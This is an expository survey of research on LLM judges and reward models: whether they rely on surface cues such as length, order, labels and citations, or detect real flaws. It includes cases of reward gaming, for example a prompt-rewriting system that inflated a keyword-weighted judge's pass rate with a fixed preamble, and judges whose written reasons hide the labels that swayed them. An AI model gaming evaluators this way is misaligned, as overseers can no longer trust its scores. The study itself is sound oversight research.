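Predicting the judges' verdicts from parts of speech closes 33% to 44% of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction, and predicting them from words closes 41% to 51%. Stephan and colleagues infer that the judges decide "to a large degree" independently of the reasoning.

That doesn't follow, because the verdicts of a perfect judge would be predictable too. The study combined grade-school problems, where both solutions are usually right, with competition problems, where often at least one is wrong. A solution about selling hair clips probably belongs to the first group and one about polynomials to the second. A classifier could predict "both correct" for the hair clips and often match the judge's verdict, even if the judge had checked every line. Writing style may also reveal which model wrote a solution, and some models were much better at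 mathematics than others.

Predicting a judge's verdicts from surface features doesn't by itself show whether the judge uses shortcuts, because the same features may predict the correct verdicts equally well. If they predict the judge's verdicts better than the correct ones, and in particular predict its mistakes, the judge probably responds to those features or to something closely related.

In the same study, when exactly one solution was right, the judges did much better if the stronger model had written it. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 94.6% of the time when Qwen2.5 14B was right and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong. On grade-school problems where Gemma was right and Qwen was wrong, it chose correctly in only 3 of 20 judgments. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. But the labels depended only on the final answer, so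 the weaker model may have reached the right answer by luck, through bad reasoning that the judge was right to distrust. The judge may also have made the same mistake as the stronger model.

### A cue that some judges use and others ignore

Tests of localization show most clearly that a cue can predict the right answer without influencing the judge. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied judges that have to name the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. One benchmark includes 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based game. Its developers inserted an error at one step of each run and then let the agent continue.

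The insertion left a trace, since the agent's written reasoning stops right after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. Picking the last step that contains any reasoning therefore locates the error 99.7% of the time, without reading the text. A simple classifier that scored the text of each step separately found the error in all 311 runs.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which Xu and Gao had not trained on these runs, scored between 56% and 59%. Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the point where the reasoning stops to the end of the run but left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. None of these two models' 361 correct answers at the old stopping point moved to the new one, so neither model followed that cue.

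Xu and Gao also trained two small open models on the benchmark's labels. These judges scored 99.7% to 100% on the original runs, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning. The added text can't explain most of that drop, because a classifier that couldn't see where the reasoning stopped lost only 9 points. Only the judges trained on the labels came to depend on this cue, although it was available to all the judges.

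Someone who compared the original scores would have preferred the judges that used the shortcut. Localization accuracy can also come from a surface cue, so a judge that uses one shortcut for the verdict and another for the location might show no localization gap.

The second shortcut can work using only a step's position in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failed runs of customer-service agents and found that many had no single step that made success impossible. In such runs, the labeled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up, usually the last. In one set of 34 runs, position alone could identify the labeled step up to 88% of the time.

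### Features that go with high reward scores

Researchers can measure how closely a reward model's scores track a feature. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that, in one reward model, the difference in score between two answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the difference in length. The correlation with hedging words such as "perhaps" was 0.07, but it rose to 0.26 after further training on pairs in which the preferred answer was more polite and contained 37% more hedges. The model may have learned to reward either hedging itself or politeness, which often involves hedging.

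Length has the same ambiguity. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of human preferences in French, cautions that a longer answer may be more complete, so correcting for length can discard information about quality.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that correcting a reward model for length can reverse its bias toward elaborate answers. It tested the model on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard ones. The model scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 42.0% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A training method meant to reduce several biases changed these scores to 74.0% and 54.3%. A correction for length alone changed them to 46.3% and 72.0%, and lowered the model's average on a separate benchmark from 74.0 to 64.6.

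### Reading a judge's activations

Verdicts and scores are only a judge's outputs. Some researchers examine its internal workings instead, partly to test whether a judge can detect a flaw without being able to express it.

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, without changing the model. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes to predict which of two answers people had labeled as better. They used 50 open models as judges and tested mainly on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface.

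| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' own verdicts | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

On the adversarial pairs, the judges' verdicts were worse than chance, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The same judges had a median of 0.89 on an easier part of the benchmark. The probe did far better than the verdicts on the adversarial pairs, but so did a rule based only on length. The probe could therefore have learned from the labels that shorter answers win on this benchmark.

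To check this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They subtracted the part of the activations that these features could predict, then trained the probe on the rest. Its accuracy fell to 0.686, so a little over half of its advantage over chance remained. Training on shuffled labels gave 0.507, which shows that the method doesn't produce a signal where there is none. On pairs balanced for length, a probe also scored higher than the verdicts, at 0.684 against 0.482.

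The remaining signal could be information about quality or a surface cue missing from the list of nine, such as tone. A probe trained on one benchmark generally didn't work on another. When probes were trained on seven of the eight benchmarks and tested on the one left out, they beat the judges' verdicts in only one of eight cases. We would expect a general sense of which answer is better to carry over more easily, so the signal may not be information about quality.

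Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that the activations contain information that predicts the human label, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. The probes support only the first claim.

For the second, the researchers changed the activations of 41 judges while they were running. In one experiment, they ran a judge twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and copied activations from one run into the other. In the typical judge, the copied activations began to flip the verdict reliably about 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became readable from the activations only about 91% of the way through. The middle layers therefore affect the decision well before the judge produces it.

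In other interventions, switching off a few components reduced the bias from answer order by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. The researchers also found a direction in the activations that tracks length, and removing it eliminated the preference for longer answers. These results are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a correlation would be, because removing the cue's internal representation changed the verdicts.

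Yet removing the length direction left the judges' agreement with human labels unchanged. If the judges had recognized the better answer and the length bias had only kept them from choosing it, removing that bias should have raised agreement. The information that the probes found evidently didn't start to determine the verdicts once the bias was gone.

The other benchmarks also give only limited support to the idea that judges know more than their verdicts express. The probes gained most where answer length predicted the human label well, and almost nothing where it didn't. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs where length is a poor predictor, the judges' verdicts scored 0.545 and the probes 0.548. On two tests that asked judges to score one answer at a time, neither the judges' scores nor the probes correlated meaningfully with human scores. The probes therefore gave little evidence that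 the judges internally represented the right answer when they failed on these tests.

These probes also do not show whether a judge has found a particular flaw, because they predict only which answer people preferred. A more direct test would train a probe to identify the first step containing an error and compare its choice with the step the judge names. If the probe were more accurate than the judge on unfamiliar kinds of problems, and a probe given only step positions and lengths were not, that would be good evidence that the judge had information about the flaw that it left out of its answer.

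## Changing surface cues and real flaws one at a time

Researchers can test directly whether a surface cue affects a judge's verdicts by editing the answers. A sound judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style, and change it when an edit inserts or repairs a flaw. The test needs both kinds of edit, because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass with style edits alone, and a judge that changes it after every edit would pass with flaw edits alone.

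### Four versions of one answer

Take the correct and the flawed solution to the problem about Andy's walk. An experimenter writes each in a plain version and in a padded version that restates the question and adds headings. Suppose two judges give the four versions these scores:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, padded | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Flawed, plain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
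| Flawed, padded | 0.6 | 2.4 |

An ordinary test might pair the padded correct solution with the plain flawed one. Both judges choose correctly, and Judge B has the wider margin, 1.8 points against 1.6. The other cells show that the flaw lowers Judge A's score by 1.5 points in either style, while padding adds only 0.1. For Judge B, the flaw lowers the score by only 0.2 points and padding adds 1.6, so it scores a padded flawed solution 1.4 points higher than a plain correct one.

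Judge B does respond to the flaw. When the two solutions have the same style, it always ranks the correct one higher, so both judges would score 100% on a test that matched the styles. But under the standard formula for reward models, Judge B's score difference of 0.2 gives the correct solution only a 55% chance of being preferred, compared with 82% for Judge A's difference of 1.5.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) name the two halves of the test in *Discretizing Reward Models*. *Discriminative ability* is how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. *Specificity* is how often it gives equally good answers the same score, within some tolerance. Benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability because they assume one answer is always better.

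In one example, a reward model from the Skywork series scored answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles. It gave −15.4 to Juan Sebastián Cabal and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles together. Jack Sock, who won no title there that year, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8. Something other than correctness, perhaps fame, must account for much of the difference in scores.

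Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that a reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good answers. This happens if the cue always moves a score by less than half the gap between adjacent quality levels. Such a model would get a perfect score on a benchmark that measures only discriminative ability.

### Crossing style with correctness

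*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a large version of the four-cell test, with about 1,300 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For general knowledge, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people confirmed the errors. They prepared every answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists.

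Each question has a correct answer and a wrong answer, each written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. In the three "easy" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the three "normal" ones, the styles match. In the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

One example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about it. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a remark on how paradoxical quantum mechanics is to the end of the wrong sentence raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66. Liu and colleagues don't give a score for the fourth combination, the correct sentence with the same remark.

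These are the results for four of the reward models they tested, where guessing scores 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron Reward, 340 billion | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM Qwen2, 7 billion | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR, 10.7 billion | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

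BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average score but opposite biases. BTRM does far better when the correct answer is elaborate, and SOLAR does better when the correct answer is plain. The length correction in *Patterning in Practice* turned a reward model biased like BTRM into one biased like SOLAR. Skywork-Reward, the best model on average, scored only 28.4% on the hard comparisons in mathematics, so a plain correct solution usually lost to an elaborate wrong one.

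The hard comparisons change more than style, though. In the general-knowledge set, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the most elaborate wrong answers average 489. An answer 12 times as long may include many correct facts alongside the wrong one, and some readers could reasonably prefer it. This problem is smaller in mathematics, where the short solutions average 319 tokens and the longest average 720.

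The normal comparisons avoid the problem by matching styles, but the averages mix very different tasks. Skywork-Reward scored 95.7% on safety questions, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on programming. In the safety questions, one answer refuses a request and the other complies, which is easier to notice than a wrong line of code. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still use the benchmark, most recently in *RightDiff* (2026).

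### Labels that say who wrote an answer, or when

A simpler experiment leaves the answers untouched and adds a sentence about where they came from. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of answers to questions on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing. After the two answers, the prompt described each one, for example as written in 2025 or in 1950. The researchers then swapped the descriptions and asked the judge again, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the answers.

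| Judge and material | Chose the first answer when its label was 2025 | Chose the first answer when its label was 1950 | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |

Labels about authorship had similar effects. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the other's source was unknown, but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The largest effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash was on stories, which it chose 22 percentage points more often when they were labeled as human-written rather than AI-written.

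The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness, and never mentioned a label. For GPT-4o and the date labels, the label must have decided at least 30 of the 100 pairs, so accurate reasons would have mentioned it fairly often. However, the requested format put the verdict before the reason, so the reasons could not have influenced the choice.

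The shifts are net figures. GPT-4o's 7-point shift in favor of human explanations over ones from an unknown source could mean that seven verdicts moved toward the human label and none moved away, or that 20 moved toward it and 13 away. The second split could easily happen by chance. The 30-point shift is too large to explain by chance, but the small shifts in the study are weak evidence.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The average shift in selection rates, ignoring direction, was about 18 points for explanations and 23 for stories. The largest shift was 74 points, when Qwen3-235B chose between stories labeled as written by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. Gender labels shifted the rates by at most 6 points and ethnicity labels by at most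 8, with no consistent direction.

How often the judges mentioned the labels varied much more than in the first study. When the labels gave the authors' education, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 76% of its reasons for choosing explanations but only 13% of its reasons for choosing stories, where the labels affected its choices most. Averaged over all judges and labels, the rates were 10% for explanations and 2% for stories.

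A judge's written reasons often didn't reflect how much a label influenced its choices. Date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, but its reasons never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing explanations, although the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. That rate counts any explicit reference to the label, so some of the mentions may have been disclaimers. An evaluator who relied on the written reasons would have missed Claude 3 Haiku's date bias and might have wrongly suspected Qwen3-235B of a strong ethnicity bias.

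Using such a label can be reasonable. The prompt didn't include a warning that the labels were invented or an instruction to ignore them. Someone who can't check a scientific explanation may sensibly trust an expert, or doubt a text from 1950. That defense is much weaker for stories, since a story's date is little evidence of its quality.

### Judges of 2024 and 2026 on the same tests

Judges sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt twice, and an experiment that didn't control for this would count those changes as bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent every original prompt twice. They measured the *excess*, which is the share of verdicts that change when a cue is added minus the share that change when the prompt is repeated.

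Swapping the order of the answers changed 15% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, but repeating the prompt changed 9%, which leaves an excess of 6 percentage points. This subtraction can slightly understate the effect, because if a cue reverses a verdict and chance reverses it back, the experiment records no change.

The researchers used answer pairs and cues from CALM, a collection of bias tests, and added some of their own. They ran 12 tests on two judges from CALM's original experiments and on five models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the excess, in verdicts per 100, for seven of the tests.

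| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Adding an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Adding an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
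| Rewriting either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

The newer judges hardly respond to the order of the answers, but they are no less biased overall than GPT-4o. Averaged over all 12 tests, the excess was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median judge of 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with padding or citations, whereas the newer judges mark them down.

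A judge that is biased against a cue looks better than it is if the cue appears only on worse answers. Lukassen and colleagues show this with another group of judges, models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. The typical one chose the better answer 66% of the time without added citations, 81% with a citation added to the worse answer, and 41% with one added to the better answer. CALM adds citations and padding only to the worse answer, so in its original form it would have recorded the bias against citations as an improvement.

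Some of these changes of verdict may be justified. The citations are fake, and one of them has Nelson Mandela commenting in an interview on the last step in a bird's development, so a judge could reasonably distrust an answer that includes it. In the pairs with emotional rewrites, both answers reach the right result and differ mainly in clarity. An angry rewrite that scolds the reader for asking may be less clear than the original, and some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgments of the same rewrites could settle whether such changes are justified.

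One of the tests introduces real flaws instead of changing surface cues. GPT-4-Turbo replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense and kept the conclusion, so the verdict should change. After subtracting chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to change its verdict in 35 of 100 cases, GPT-4o in 1, and the 2026 judges in 2 to 10. However, the test is very easy because the nonsense is obvious. In one altered answer, the price of a magazine depends on "the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale". Good results are therefore weak evidence that a judge would notice a missing step or a reversed sign.

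### Edits to worked solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made subtler changes, using GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the edits leave the mathematics unchanged, and the other four create a mismatch with the question, insert an unsupported assumption or remove the question. The researchers then measured how much the edits changed the scores that two process reward models gave on a scale from 0 to 1.

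| Edit | Average change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Average change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making the steps shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Inserting an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substituting an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
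| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The changes in wording had little effect on either model. But they were mild, such as replacing "Compute the sum of the first three terms" with "Add the initial three numbers together", so larger differences in style might still have an effect.

The models detected the inserted assumptions unevenly. The Qwen model's score often fell from near 1 to near 0, but in many cases it barely moved. Skywork's scores usually fell much less. A small change isn't always a failure, because some of the assumptions may have been harmless. In one example, the altered solution assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20, then continues with the original calculation. If nothing later depends on that assumption, a judge could reasonably treat it as a minor fault.

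Tiwari and colleagues report that the Qwen model mostly kept its high scores when a solution was paired with an unrelated question, such as a solution about Jeff's walk to work with a question about the length of a rope. They say that Skywork reliably penalized such mismatches, usually by about 0.8. The averages in the table are hard to reconcile with this account, since Skywork's score fell by only 0.20 on average, while Qwen's fell by 0.32. Qwen's average could reflect many unchanged scores and some sharp drops, but the comparison between the two models needs checking.

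The Qwen model, the smaller of the two that Zhang and colleagues released, locates errors well on ProcessBench. That result can disagree with tests that change one feature at a time, because ProcessBench always pairs a solution with its own question. A judge can do well there by checking the steps against each other, without testing whether the solution answers the question.

Yet changing only the numbers in the question lowered this model's score by 0.85. The model seems to compare a solution with its question when the two nearly match, but to miss the mismatch when they have nothing in common. Its training data may have contained few complete mismatches, which would rarely occur in ordinary use. In earlier tests, Xu and colleagues likewise found that changing a question's numbers affected scores more than removing the question.

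Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models may mainly detect fluent writing in the style of mathematical reasoning. The edits don't support this conclusion for the Qwen model. An unsupported assumption in fluent prose lowered its score by 0.78 on average, while rewording lowered it by 0.01. The conclusion fits Skywork somewhat better, but even its score fell by 0.45 when the numbers in the question changed and the solution stayed equally fluent.

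### Separating the threshold from the ability to detect flaws

A cue can also make a judge stricter or more lenient without changing how well it distinguishes good work from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of flawed work that a judge rejects and F the share of sound work that it rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

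c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.16) = −1, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) = 1. The first quantity, d′, measures *sensitivity*, or how well the judge tells flawed work from sound. The second, c, measures its *threshold* for rejection and becomes more negative as the judge grows readier to reject.

A judge that rejects 84% of flawed work and 16% of sound work has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Another that rejects 98% of flawed work and 50% of sound work also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1. On an even mixture of flawed and sound work, the first judge is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, entirely because the second has a stricter threshold.

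In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used these measures to study the effect of a record of procedure, a written account of the checks an AI assistant says it has made. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements, such as low prices and good service. The recommendation either meets them all or violates one. The judge always sees customer reviews that reveal the violation. Only the record and the labels on the reviews vary.

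Five judges became more likely to reject good recommendations when the record was full of claimed checks, though one might expect such a record to make them less careful. The table combines their results for the version of the task in which the reviews don't identify the restaurant they describe.

| Record | Flawed recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
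| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed account of each check | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed account and a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the record changed the judges' threshold but not their sensitivity. The rise in false alarms is well supported, since it remained when they left out any one task. The claim about sensitivity depends on very few misses. Each row covers about 285 judgments of flawed recommendations, and the judges missed about four without a record and none with a detailed one. The extra false alarms alone would have lowered d′ by about 0.5, but the judges no longer made those four misses, which offset the drop. When a judge misses nothing, z(H) is infinite, so the reported d′ depends on a statistical correction. Showing that sensitivity stayed the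 same would require harder tasks, on which judges miss more flaws.

The effect differed greatly between judges. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of the sound recommendations without a record and 96% with the most elaborate record. The rate rose only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Part of the problem was that the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant. About 60% of the false alarms included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. When the researchers added labels, that complaint disappeared and false alarms became much less common. But for three of the five judges, the false alarm rate still rose as the record became more detailed, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the judge treated a requirement as unmet when the reviews merely didn't confirm it.

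A test of localization would not have revealed any of this, because it uses only flawed items. When the judges rejected a flawed recommendation, they named the requirement it violated 98% of the time, with or without a record.

### When a verdict doesn't follow an edit

When a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that should have changed it, the judge may not have perceived the edit, so the unchanged verdict does not prove that it ignores the evidence. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) make this point about judges that read images in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, but it applies to text as well.

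Suppose a chart has a bar that reaches 40, and a written solution says it reaches 60. A judge that uses the chart should reject the solution. An experimenter then redraws the bar to reach 60, which makes the solution correct. The usual *grounding score* is the share of verdicts that change after such edits, minus the share that change when the experimenter only re-saves the image in a different encoding. A judge will score zero if it never looks at the chart, or if it looks but misreads the redrawn bar.

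The proposed control uses the original chart and has the judge score two solutions, one that gives the bar's height as 40 and one that gives it as 60. Both are equally plausible as text, so a judge that ignores the chart should prefer the correct one no more than half the time. A judge that prefers it much more often must be using the chart, whatever its grounding score is.

The control also helps estimate how often the judge misses the edit. Let D be the detection rate on the original images, G the grounding score and N the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. Khanbayov and Kurban assume that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it agrees with the text. Under this assumption, the judge reads a share D of the original images correctly and a share G + N of the edited images. The difference, D − G − N, is the loss in reading accuracy caused by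 the edit. For example, a judge with D = 0.80, G = 0.40 and N = 0.05 would read 80% of the originals and 45% of the edited images correctly, a loss of 35 percentage points.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four sets of images. On the two larger sets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to features that it could read. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and image set, the grounding score was below 0.20 even though the detection rate was above 0.5. An evaluator who saw only the grounding score might have discarded those judges for ignoring the images.

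In the clearest case, Llama 3.2 Vision detected the inserted error in all 22 science questions but had a grounding score of zero. Taken literally, these results mean it read every original image correctly and none of the edited ones, which is hard to believe. The yes-or-no verdict may be responsible, since Khanbayov and Kurban found that on this set a judge's underlying score could change without crossing the cutoff for a different verdict.

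Another of their experiments casts doubt on poor perception as the general explanation. If judges overlook edits because the edits are too small, larger edits should change more verdicts. The researchers varied how much they changed the bars in charts. Larger changes produced no clear increase in changed verdicts for three of four judges, and only a slight increase for the fourth. The judges may have seen the new bar and given it less weight than the text. The control can show that a judge uses the original image, but it can't distinguish an edit the judge missed from one it saw and discounted.

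For written solutions, the closest equivalent is to show the judge the altered step by itself, as Mittal and Arike did with o4-mini. If the judge can't recognize the error even then, its unchanged verdict on the full solution shows a lack of knowledge and isn't evidence that it relies on style.

Recording scores as well as verdicts would help with both halves of the test. Lukassen and colleagues found that, for judges that return probabilities, adding a citation to the worse answer, swapping the order of the answers, claiming a majority or changing the tone often moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. In the typical judge, this happened on 19% to 24% of the prompts, about as often as the verdict changed.

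## Training judges on reasons, and training models against judges

Developers usually reward a judge in training only for its verdict, which might explain why its reasons are often poor. Researchers have tested this by training copies of the same judge with and without a reward for good reasons. Some then used each copy to train other models, to see whether poorer reasons in the judge led to worse results.

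### What happens to the reasons when only the verdict counts

Binghai Wang and colleagues, who devised the measure of rationale consistency, trained judges on HelpSteer3, the collection of answer pairs with written human comments. For each pair, the judge wrote several analyses, each with a list of reasons and a verdict. The training made analyses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. One copy of the judge received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the human choice, while the other's reward also depended on how well its reasons matched the human ones.

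The two copies earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, but their reasons diverged. Rationale consistency, the average share of the human reasons that a judge also gives, fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 with verdict-only training and rose to 0.3718 with the combined reward. On the separate creative-writing test, it fell from 0.2385 to 0.1677 with verdict-only training and rose only to 0.2526 with the combined reward. Verdict-only training therefore worsened an existing problem, since the judge matched only about a quarter of the human reasons before training.

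The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, check each reason for seven common faults. The fault that grew most was one-sided praise, which credits one answer without comparing it with the other. It rose from 17.76% to 61.97% of reasons with verdict-only training and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. Binghai Wang and colleagues think the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. But the verdict-only reward doesn't depend on the written reasons, so the judge may still have compared the answers carefully and just stopped writing the comparison down.

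Results on unfamiliar pairs suggest that combined training changed how the judges choose as well as what they write. On JudgeBench, the larger judge chose correctly 75.7% of the time after verdict-only training and 82.0% after combined training. A smaller judge scored 70.0% and 79.1%. If the test had 350 pairs, which would fit these percentages, the differences are 22 and 32 pairs. On RM-Bench, the combined reward added two to three points. The two copies had looked equally good on the training data, as we would expect if the verdict-only copy had learned shortcuts that work there and fail elsewhere.

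But the combined reward may also help simply because it gives more feedback. If every analysis of a pair reaches the right verdict, a verdict-only reward scores them all the same, and the judge learns nothing from that pair. The combined reward still gives a higher score to analyses with better reasons. Binghai Wang and colleagues also don't report JudgeBench scores for these judges before training, so we can't tell whether verdict-only training lowered the scores or the combined reward raised them.

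Lai and colleagues found that verdict-only training damages some judges' reasons more than others'. After this training, the share of Qwen3-14B's correct choices that lacked the reference reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3, and by about nine points on each of two other datasets. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the share changed by no more than about two points on any of the three.

### Combining the two rewards

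In Binghai Wang and colleagues' method, the reward for a judge's reasons depends on their order as well as their content. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one, they count the matches up to and including that reason and divide by its position in the list. They then add these fractions and divide by the number of human reasons. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16.

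This encourages the judge to put important reasons first, but there is no penalty for reasons at the end of the list that match nothing. A judge could therefore add many weak reasons there, since some might match. Longer lists can't explain the rise in rationale consistency, because the test for it allows every judge the same number of reasons.

The researchers multiply this score by the verdict reward, which is 0 or 1. The judge therefore gets no reward if none of its reasons match, or if its verdict is wrong despite good reasons. If the researchers added the two rewards instead, a judge that chose by length could still get the full verdict reward with worthless reasons.

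Rewarding only the judge's reasons failed because nothing required its verdicts to follow from them. A judge trained this way could list three serious faults in an answer and still choose it.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues use a milder combination. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, plus a bonus if the judge's critique overlaps enough with the human critique. A lucky guess still earns most of the reward. They measure overlap with an F1 score, which penalizes the judge for making many arguments that aren't in the human critique. When they used recall instead, which has no such penalty, the judge tended to exploit it.

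Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. They trained this *meta reward model* on HelpSteer3, then used it to score critiques on the rest of the 164,000 training pairs. Because the judge's critiques change during training, they kept updating the meta reward model on pairs with human critiques. A version they left unchanged became steadily less accurate. They also tried giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques, but this worked worse than giving no bonus. They attribute this to critiques of the same quality earning higher rewards on some pairs than on others.

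The reward for reasons improved a 7-billion-parameter judge's selection accuracy on all seven test sets. Zongqi Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8%, up from 61.6% without the reward. But their seven listed scores for the improved judge average 63.4%, so the gain appears to be 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The judge's language changed more clearly, as its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge, which relied more on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

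Systems can also exploit a reward for reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote prompts to improve its results. One of its judges scored written reasons and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The system added a fixed preamble full of those keywords to every explanation, which raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without adding substance.

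### Checking whether the objections are real

A judge of mathematical proofs can be right about a proof's quality and wrong about what is missing. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe this as a serious weakness in their own first training method. Experts had scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The judge, which they call a verifier, had to list any problems and predict the score. Its reward was

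1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

Suppose a proof earns a score of 0.5 because it skips a small case. A verifier that also gives it 0.5, but cites an imaginary gap somewhere else, gets the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore added *meta-verification*, in which another model checks whether the problems the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score. Experts graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same.

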